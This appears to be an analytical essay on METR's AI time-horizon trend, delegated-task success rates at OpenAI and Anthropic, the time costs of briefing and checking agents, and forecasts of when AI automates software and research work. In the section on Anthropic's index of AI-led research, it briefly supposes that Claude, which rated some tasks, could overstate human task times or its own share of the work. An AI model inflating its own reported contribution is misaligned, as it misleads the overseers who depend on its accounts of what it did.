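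Witkin argues that METR paid the engineers to be slow, because they earned $50 to $100 an hour. But they also got a bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. On a task that takes three hours on average, the speed bonus was worth $300 to someone earning $100 an hour. If three equally fast people attempt the task, each has a one-in-three chance of winning that bonus, which is worth $100 on average. Taking an extra hour also earns $100, so the two incentives roughly cancel. Someone who expects to be slow has less reason to hurry, but she gains from stalling only if she has no other paid work for that hour. Witkin shows that hourly pay could have made the times too long, but doesn't show that it did.

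Witkin and METR agree that people with the right background would finish the tasks faster, but they disagree about whether this affects the trend. Witkin argues that specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the true range of task lengths is narrower and the true doubling time is longer.

Kwa answers that METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so even an error that grows with length has little effect on the doubling time. If specialists could do the longest tasks in a tenth of the recorded time but the shortest no faster, the range would shrink to a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. Progress would be noticeably slower but still fast.

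The answer is weaker for short periods, which contain fewer doublings. Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if its time estimates for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low.

Witkin is right that METR's error bars treat the human completion times as exact, and he expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included that uncertainty, the error bars for individual time horizons became 14% wider. This calculation accounts for chance differences between the people METR timed, but not for the possibility that the whole group is slower than other engineers.

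Replying to readers on Transformer, which published his article, Witkin maintained that the graph should not change anyone's view of how fast AI is improving. He rejected METR's results from other domains because many of the human completion times are guesses and because AI companies train their models for all of these tests. Kwa defends the long-run doubling time, but not the exact horizon of any single model. When METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

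Kwa has the stronger argument about the trend. The MIT study also found rapid improvement, and it avoids most of the faults Witkin lists because it used no contractors, scoring programs or public coding problems. But its flat curves support Witkin's doubts about using METR's hours to predict which office tasks AI can take over.

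## Human hours, agent hours and checking time in real workplaces

The dispute over METR's graph is about test results, which since September 2026 can be compared with data from real work. OpenAI now publishes how often AI agents finish tasks that its researchers give them, and Google and Anthropic have released related figures. A researcher who delegates a task has to explain it and check the result. METR's time horizon leaves out this effort, so a success rate alone doesn't show how much of her time an agent saves.

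### How often agents finish delegated research

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. In March the figure was 23%. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these results from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

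The hours estimate how long a person would need, but readers can easily mistake them for the agents' running time. Fortune (2026) wrote of "tasks that took agents between four and eight hours" when discussing OpenAI's earlier figures.

OpenAI explained its method in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) and updated the method for November. In September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 35 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

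According to the September edition, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such help partly explains how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, while the 35% in November covers only work that agents finished without help.

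Between March and October, researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise in success doesn't come only from better models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of checks from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% with the same model.

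The mix of tasks can also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks than before. If the tasks within each group got harder, the models improved by more than the success rates show.

### Hours on tests, minutes at work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% time horizons from two sources. One is delegated work at OpenAI and Google. The other is models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, converted into time horizons on METR's scale.

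For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while the 80% horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The converted figure is therefore 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Naam also tried the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress, and got ratios of 111 and 114.

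A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates also gives an 80% horizon of minutes, even though agents finish nearly half of all three-hour tasks. The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of three and six hours and draws METR's logistic curve through both points. In October, the log-odds of success fall from −0.16 to −0.62 when the task doubles in length, a drop of 0.46. An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches when three hours is halved 3.4 times, at about 17 minutes.

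| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on three-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on six-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this calculation the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. This flattening may partly explain why Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He would have found faster growth at 50%.

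Naam lists three objections to his comparison, one of which is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index into hours adds error, especially for long tasks, so this objection would be serious if the gap were twofold, but an error by a factor of 33 is much harder to believe.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check. But a lead for Anthropic could not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for those same models.

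The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, whereas METR's tasks have known solutions. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the others would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 17. If 30% were impossible, that horizon would be 82 minutes. Impossible tasks change the 50% horizon much less, which is one reason to prefer it here.

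The human hours may differ too, because METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on a few problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, work that takes her 12 minutes could take a contractor new to the project between 1 and 3.6 hours. That difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

An agent may also need help for reasons other than reaching the limit of its ability. A researcher who can answer an agent's questions has little reason to write complete instructions, and she may interrupt the agent because she has changed her mind. METR's agents, by contrast, get full instructions at the start.

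The data show that an employer shouldn't expect an agent with an 80% benchmark horizon of seven hours to succeed at four out of five seven-hour tasks that her staff give it, but they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. They best support a comparison between OpenAI's own figures for March and October, and the main reservation about that comparison is the change in tasks.

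### When delegating saves time

A failed task costs more than the agent's running time, because somebody has spent time explaining it and finding out that it failed. If p is the chance of success, and a person does the whole task herself after a failure, then:

expected human time = briefing + checking + (1 − p) × doing it oneself

Suppose a researcher could do a task herself in three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes her 20 minutes and checking the result takes 40, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. If it fails, she does the task herself, so her expected time is 1 + (0.54 × 3), or about 2.6 hours. The agent saves her about 23 minutes on average, even though it succeeds nearly half the time.

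Delegating saves time only if the agent's success rate, p, is greater than the time she spends briefing and checking divided by the time she would need to do the task herself. Here briefing and checking take one hour and the task would take her three, so the break-even rate is one third. OpenAI's agents were below that rate in March and above it in October. The same is true of six-hour tasks if briefing and checking take two hours.

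| Task and overhead | Expected human time, March | Expected human time, October |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour task, one hour of briefing and checking | 3.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Six-hour task, two hours of briefing and checking | 7.2 hours | 5.9 hours |

A modest rise in success can therefore turn a small loss into a small gain. Choosing tasks well has a larger effect. If the 79% success rate for checks on training runs applied to three-hour tasks with the same overhead, delegating such a task would take 1.6 hours of human time. Delegating inference code, with a 25% success rate, would take 3.25 hours, more than writing it oneself.

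The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. Suppose she misses one in four, and later spends six hours tracing the error and redoing the work each time. Her expected time rises to just over three hours, so delegating no longer saves time. But on the day she delegates the task, she spends only 2.2 hours on average, including time spent on the failures she catches. A survey that evening would record a saving of 48 minutes.

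Partly useful failures have the opposite effect. If a failed attempt leaves her with half of the work done, she needs only another hour and a half to finish, and her expected time falls to 1.8 hours. Delegating would then save time even if the agent never finished anything. OpenAI's 46% counts only successes without help, so it excludes tasks that needed one short correction. Using 46% in the formula therefore adds three hours of the researcher's time for a problem that may have taken her ten minutes to fix.

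The formula counts only human time. If an hour of her time costs $100, saving 23 minutes is worth $38, and an agent that costs more than that to run loses money. Speed may still justify the cost if she needs the result today and has no free time.

Her own speed also matters. Someone who knows the code and could finish the task in an hour saves no time with an agent that takes an hour to brief and check, even if it always succeeds.

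### METR's trials with developers

In July 2025, METR published an experiment by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

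The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the experiment, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this means they needed 2 hours 23 minutes with it but thought they had needed 1 hour 36 minutes.

The developers who slowed down were using models from early 2025, and METR has since found that newer models speed developers up. The gap between how much time people think they spend and how much they actually spend will stay relevant for longer, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a survey in which its engineers and researchers reported a 50% gain in productivity. They reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

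METR's follow-up trial had a different problem. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. For a developer with ten two-hour tasks, AI might cut five to 30 minutes each and leave the other five unchanged, reducing her total from 20 hours to 12.5. If she withheld the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would show no saving.

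Developers had also started to run several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents on three two-hour tasks and all finish after two hours, each task has taken as long as before, but she has completed six hours' worth of work in two hours. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the estimate from its raw data, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. It is changing the trial's design and looking at alternatives, such as automatically analysing transcripts of agents' work.

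Company records avoid the bad guesses and the refusals. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. This is stronger evidence than a survey, but employees weren't assigned tools at random, and producing more code doesn't always mean making more progress.

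### Why an agent hour is not a labour hour

An agent hour is one hour of running time by one AI agent. Companies have begun to compare agent hours with the hours their staff work. But a task that takes a person three hours can take very different numbers of agent hours, so agent hours can't simply be counted as extra staff.

| What happens | Agent hours | Human hours of work completed |
|---|---|---|
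| One agent finishes the task in 20 minutes | 0.3 | 3 |
| One agent finishes it after ten hours | 10 | 3 |
| Five agents try for an hour each, and a researcher keeps the best result | 5 | 3 |
| One agent runs for eight hours and fails | 8 | 0 |

Total agent hours can rise without any more work getting done, because a slower or more wasteful agent runs for longer. Labour hours have a similar weakness, but a person can work only so many hours in a day, and an employer who pays for those hours has a reason to use them well.

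In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 agent hours. The mid-August figure was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent hours and notes that the total includes simultaneous agents and subagents (agents started by other agents). More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once.

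OpenAI's staff don't seem to value an agent hour as much as a human one. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents raise each person's output by two thirds. Dividing that gain among 5.7 agent workdays makes an agent hour worth about seven minutes of a researcher's time. This is a rough estimate based on a hypothetical question, and METR's developers showed how badly people can judge such gains.

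At Anthropic, the hours of interactive AI agents overtook employees' hours in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. But *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. If the August agent hours include the same share of waiting, agents actively worked about 1.2 hours for every hour an employee worked.

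Employees can't read everything the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues used the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, to calculate how long reading it all would take. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
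|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all the output at 250 words a minute would take about half of the working week across all non-technical employees. An engineer would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Nobody has to read all of it, since a program can test much of the code. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for ordinary prose, and a lawyer looking for a mistake in a contract reads more slowly, so the text that people do have to check probably takes longer than this estimate.

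Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which means managing agents instead of doing the task themselves. They write specifications for groups of agents, have one agent review another's output, and give agents performance reviews. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. One engineer used an agent to sort other agents' requests, which makes sense given a complaint in the study that agents don't distinguish urgent requests from trivial ones. The engineer compared them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger.

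Briefing and checking therefore limit how many agents one person can use well. If they take an hour per task, a researcher could get through at most eight tasks in an eight-hour day, and only if none failed. If agents succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks and she redoes the failures herself, she finishes about three tasks a day, compared with 2.7 if she did everything herself. More agents wouldn't raise that number unless they succeeded more often or took less of her time.

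### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic has tried to measure agents' contribution in human hours instead of running time. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI, so that the public can follow the pace of progress. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

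The index weights tasks by the time people would need to do them, so it is a share of time. The estimates of exposed hours for the whole economy are also shares of time, but they measure what AI could do rather than what it did.

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's index of 26%. The index also doesn't mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers, or that they have 26% of their time free. Staff still supervise the work that Claude leads, and some of that work may be extra. In Anthropic's survey from December 2025, 27% of the work done with Claude's help was tasks that employees wouldn't otherwise have done. If the same were true of the work Claude leads, removing the extra tasks would lower the index from 26% to about 20%.

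Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index. A model that overestimates how long people take, or how much of a task it did itself, would raise its own score. People could check a sample of tasks to estimate how large this error is.

Weighting by time has another weakness in research, where a short decision can matter more than weeks of work. Choosing which experiment to run may take an hour and determine what a team does for a month. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November edition still criticised agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. That change would barely affect an index based on hours, even though it may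 matter more than a large rise in delegated bug fixes.

The pace of AI depends most on whether these hours produce better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to measure this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, since research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

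A company with six agent hours for every employee hour would have seven times its former labour if the two kinds of hour were equal. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is far below that, but the comparison can't show exactly how many agent hours equal one employee hour, because research also depends on computing power and more labour rarely speeds it up in proportion. METR also had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

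## Projecting task lengths into dates for automation

Many forecasts of when AI will automate a kind of work start from METR's time horizon. The forecaster picks a task length she thinks matters, assumes the horizon will keep doubling, and calculates when it will reach that length.

### From a doubling time to a date

The calculation needs only three numbers:

months to reach horizon H = doubling time in months × log₂(H ÷ present horizon)

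Faisal reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the task length for the best models at about one work week, or 40 hours. A work month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings. The projections in the table start from 20 November, the date of the update.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (July 2027) | 14 months (February 2028) |
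| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (July 2028) | 39.5 months (March 2030) |

Using METR's first doubling time instead of its latest moves the projected date for tasks that take a work month by seven months, and the date for tasks that take a work year by more than a year and a half.

An error in the starting point matters less, because it moves every date by the same amount. An error by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, shifts the dates by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Someone who needs an 80% success rate instead of 50% has to start from a horizon about five times shorter, which adds eight months at the fast rate or 16 at the slow one.

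### What a month or a year of work means

The work month is the threshold in Ngo's "one-month AGI". Kwa and colleagues also used it in 2025, when they projected that AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years, if their results carried over to real work.

Forecasts about whole teams of programmers use longer thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, had assumed that this would require an 80% horizon of three years. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered the requirement to one year. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months.

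The right length is hard to determine, partly because a month of work may not be a single task. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully work together on debugging one failing test. They could split an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, but would keep getting in each other's way. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and companies nearly always divide projects that would take one person several years.

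If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But in that case the project requires a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one, which at the fast rate is 11 months away instead of 17.

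The projected date also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for those in METR's test. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so two forecasters who agree about everything else could predict dates 16 months apart for "a year of software work" because they have different kinds of task in mind.

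### Will the doublings get faster or slower?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested that doublings might get faster, because the calendar time a large team needs may reflect a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs. On METR's older tasks the two were about the same. Suppose a team can finish a 2,000-hour project in 160 hours but can't finish a 20-hour task any faster than one person. Going from the short task to the long project is then three doublings of team time but 6.6 doublings of one person's time. The horizon METR reports would grow more than twice as fast as before, even if the underlying rate of progress stayed the same.

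AI systems also help to build their successors, which could shorten the time each doubling takes. If AI ever does better than people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and doublings at a steady rate can't reach infinity by any date. Anyone who expects such a system by 2035, for example, therefore has to expect the doublings to speed up before then, though this argument doesn't show when.

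Small changes in the doubling time add up. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work year in 20 months. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches a work year in 16 months and becomes infinite after 36. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches a work year in 26 months.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one of the 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Project's model, the one that sets whether the doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight adjustable numbers and predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

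The main argument for a slowdown is that AI companies can't increase their computing power and staff this fast forever. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both to slow. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to additional computing power. If companies stopped adding computing power and nothing else changed, a doubling time of 3.6 months would rise to about eight, and time horizons would take 44 months to reach a work year.

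Some of the recent speed may also be impossible to repeat. AI companies have put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Raising that share from 1% to 50% makes this training 50 times larger, but raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles it. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

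### From task length to a share of working hours

Even if an employer knew when AI would reach a 167-hour horizon, she would also need to know how many labour hours her staff spend on tasks of each length to estimate how much of their work it could do by then. For example, a small firm might do the following work in a month.

| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
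| Analyses | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Projects | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI succeeds at every task up to its horizon and fails at every longer one. With a one-hour horizon, it can do 92% of the firm's tasks, but these make up only 30% of the hours worked. With a five-hour horizon, it can do 99% of the tasks, which make up half of the hours. Growing the horizon from five hours to 50 takes a year at the fast rate, but doesn't let AI do any more of the firm's work. When the horizon reaches 100 hours, AI can also do the tasks that make up the other half of the hours.

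Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, estimates this missing step for AI research. He makes the same simplifying assumption about the horizon. He also assumes that the hours in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which they thin out at a steady rate as length increases. For a task length T above four hours:

share of hours in tasks longer than T = share in tasks longer than 4 hours × (T ÷ 4)^(−k)

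A larger k means that fewer hours are spent on very long tasks. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, using the 96 METR tasks longer than a minute that people had completed under timed conditions. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work and leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40%. He compares these tasks with 246 real ones from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers.

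| | METR's timed tasks | Developers' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| Share of tasks longer than 4 hours | 16% | 9% |
| Share of hours in those tasks | 74% | 32% |
| Share of hours in tasks longer than 8 hours | 37% | 10% |
| Estimate of k | 1.31 | 1.87 |

By this count, a system with a four-hour horizon could do 84% of METR's timed tasks but only 26% of the hours in them.

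Tadepalli uses k to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Two things would have to happen quickly enough. AI would have to take over the tasks that still need people, and it would have to become cheaper to run, so that the same chips could do more research. He expresses each as a return on research effort that has to exceed 1. For the first:

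capability return = (k × software's share of horizon growth × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and both growth rates are continuous rates per year. His main estimates give (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5, well above 1. The return for running costs is only 1.07. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

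Knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty in this result, while a better estimate of how fast horizons grow would remove almost none.

### Do benchmark tasks represent a job?

METR chose its tasks to cover a wide range of lengths, not to match how often people do them. If a test has 80 one-hour tasks and four 20-hour tasks, half of its hours are in the 20-hour tasks. If the designers add four more 20-hour tasks, that share rises to two thirds without any change in the work people do.

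Tadepalli also has little data on the tasks that matter most for dates in 2027 and later. The longest timed task in his sample took 18.5 hours, so he has to extrapolate for anything longer. The developers' tasks come from real work, but METR had asked for tasks of no more than two hours, which excludes most of the long ones. When he fitted the same formula to METR's tasks of at least one hour, instead of at least four, k fell to 0.52. Each doubling would then automate 30% of the remaining work, compared with 73% at the developers' value of 1.87.

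With a 40-hour horizon, the formula implies that only 3.6% of research hours would still need people, and with a 20-hour horizon, 9%. But in August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own index. The gap shows how far benchmark tasks are from a real job. Tadepalli doesn't make this calculation, because he only needs to know how fast the human share shrinks. His conclusion about capability is less fragile than the estimate of that share, since a k of 0.52 would still give a return of about 1.4 if his other main estimates are right.

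Failures on tasks within the horizon could explain some of the gap, as could the less clear goals of real work. Research may also contain many more long tasks than the test does. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time. This calculation needs that kind of data, but Anthropic has published only the totals. Nobody has collected such data for most other jobs.

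People may also start using AI for a task later than the date when it becomes capable of it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, projected horizons to estimate when companies might build their own software instead of buying it. In one survey they cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase because it could build the software with AI agents. Yet purchased software's share of US investment grew. Malo and colleagues call their projection an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

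### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours.

Her forecast depended mostly on which doubling time she used. The long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 17 hours by the end of December, and she went higher because progress might have sped up. The 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later gives 32 hours.

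By 5 March, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous best model, had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. She put more weight on the results behind that number. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a working C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months to write. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

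METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well above her first forecast and well below her second. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact, and a model released in December could still do better. But her first forecast was clearly too low, even though she works on AI forecasting and had deliberately gone above the trend.

### AI 2027 and its updates

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI automating programming and then AI research during 2027. Its authors expected horizons to double much more often than every seven months, partly because AI would speed up its own development. Their forecasting model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Co-author Eli Lifland put his own median at 2030 because he distrusted the model.

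In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027.

The group also stopped relying mainly on horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

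months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Uplift would therefore reach the required level in May 2028.

The uplift needed is easier to reason about than a horizon, but the present uplift is harder to measure. METR's follow-up trial with developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low. The same formula gives 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2 and 44 months from 1.04. Kokotajlo relied partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, though the developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

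Three months later, the forecasts had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this AI would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

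They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, five months ahead of the scenario.

Both numbers are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and it described the 80% as a guess. At 1.1, AI's contribution would almost disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The forecast moved this far because of one estimate from one company, so it could easily move back.

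### Why a panel of experts expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, economists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

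Those dates assume that it arrives this century, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply that the chance of it having arrived reaches 50% only by the late 2050s.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools | mid-2028 |
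| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | It would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The definitions explain much of the gap. The AI Futures Project asks about one kind of work at a leading AI company. The panel's definition includes lawyers, teachers and managers, and AI has to outperform these professionals at 90% or more of their useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If AI doesn't meet this standard in a single occupation, such as psychotherapy, until 2045, the panel's milestone can't arrive earlier, even if AI takes over all programming in 2028.

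But the two groups also disagree about the same measure, so different definitions of automation can't fully explain their disagreement. The panel forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on METR-style software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast from April requires an 80% horizon of a year by mid-2028, which is eight doublings beyond eight hours.

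The experts probably underestimated the pace of progress on this question. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching eight hours in 2030, even in January, would mean doubling only every 18 months. The experts also expected about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, November's 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, so AI may already have reached the experts' 2030 milestone.

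This doesn't refute the date of 2050, because an expert can underestimate progress on software tests and still be right that most occupations will change slowly. The experts also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that general intelligence would arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.
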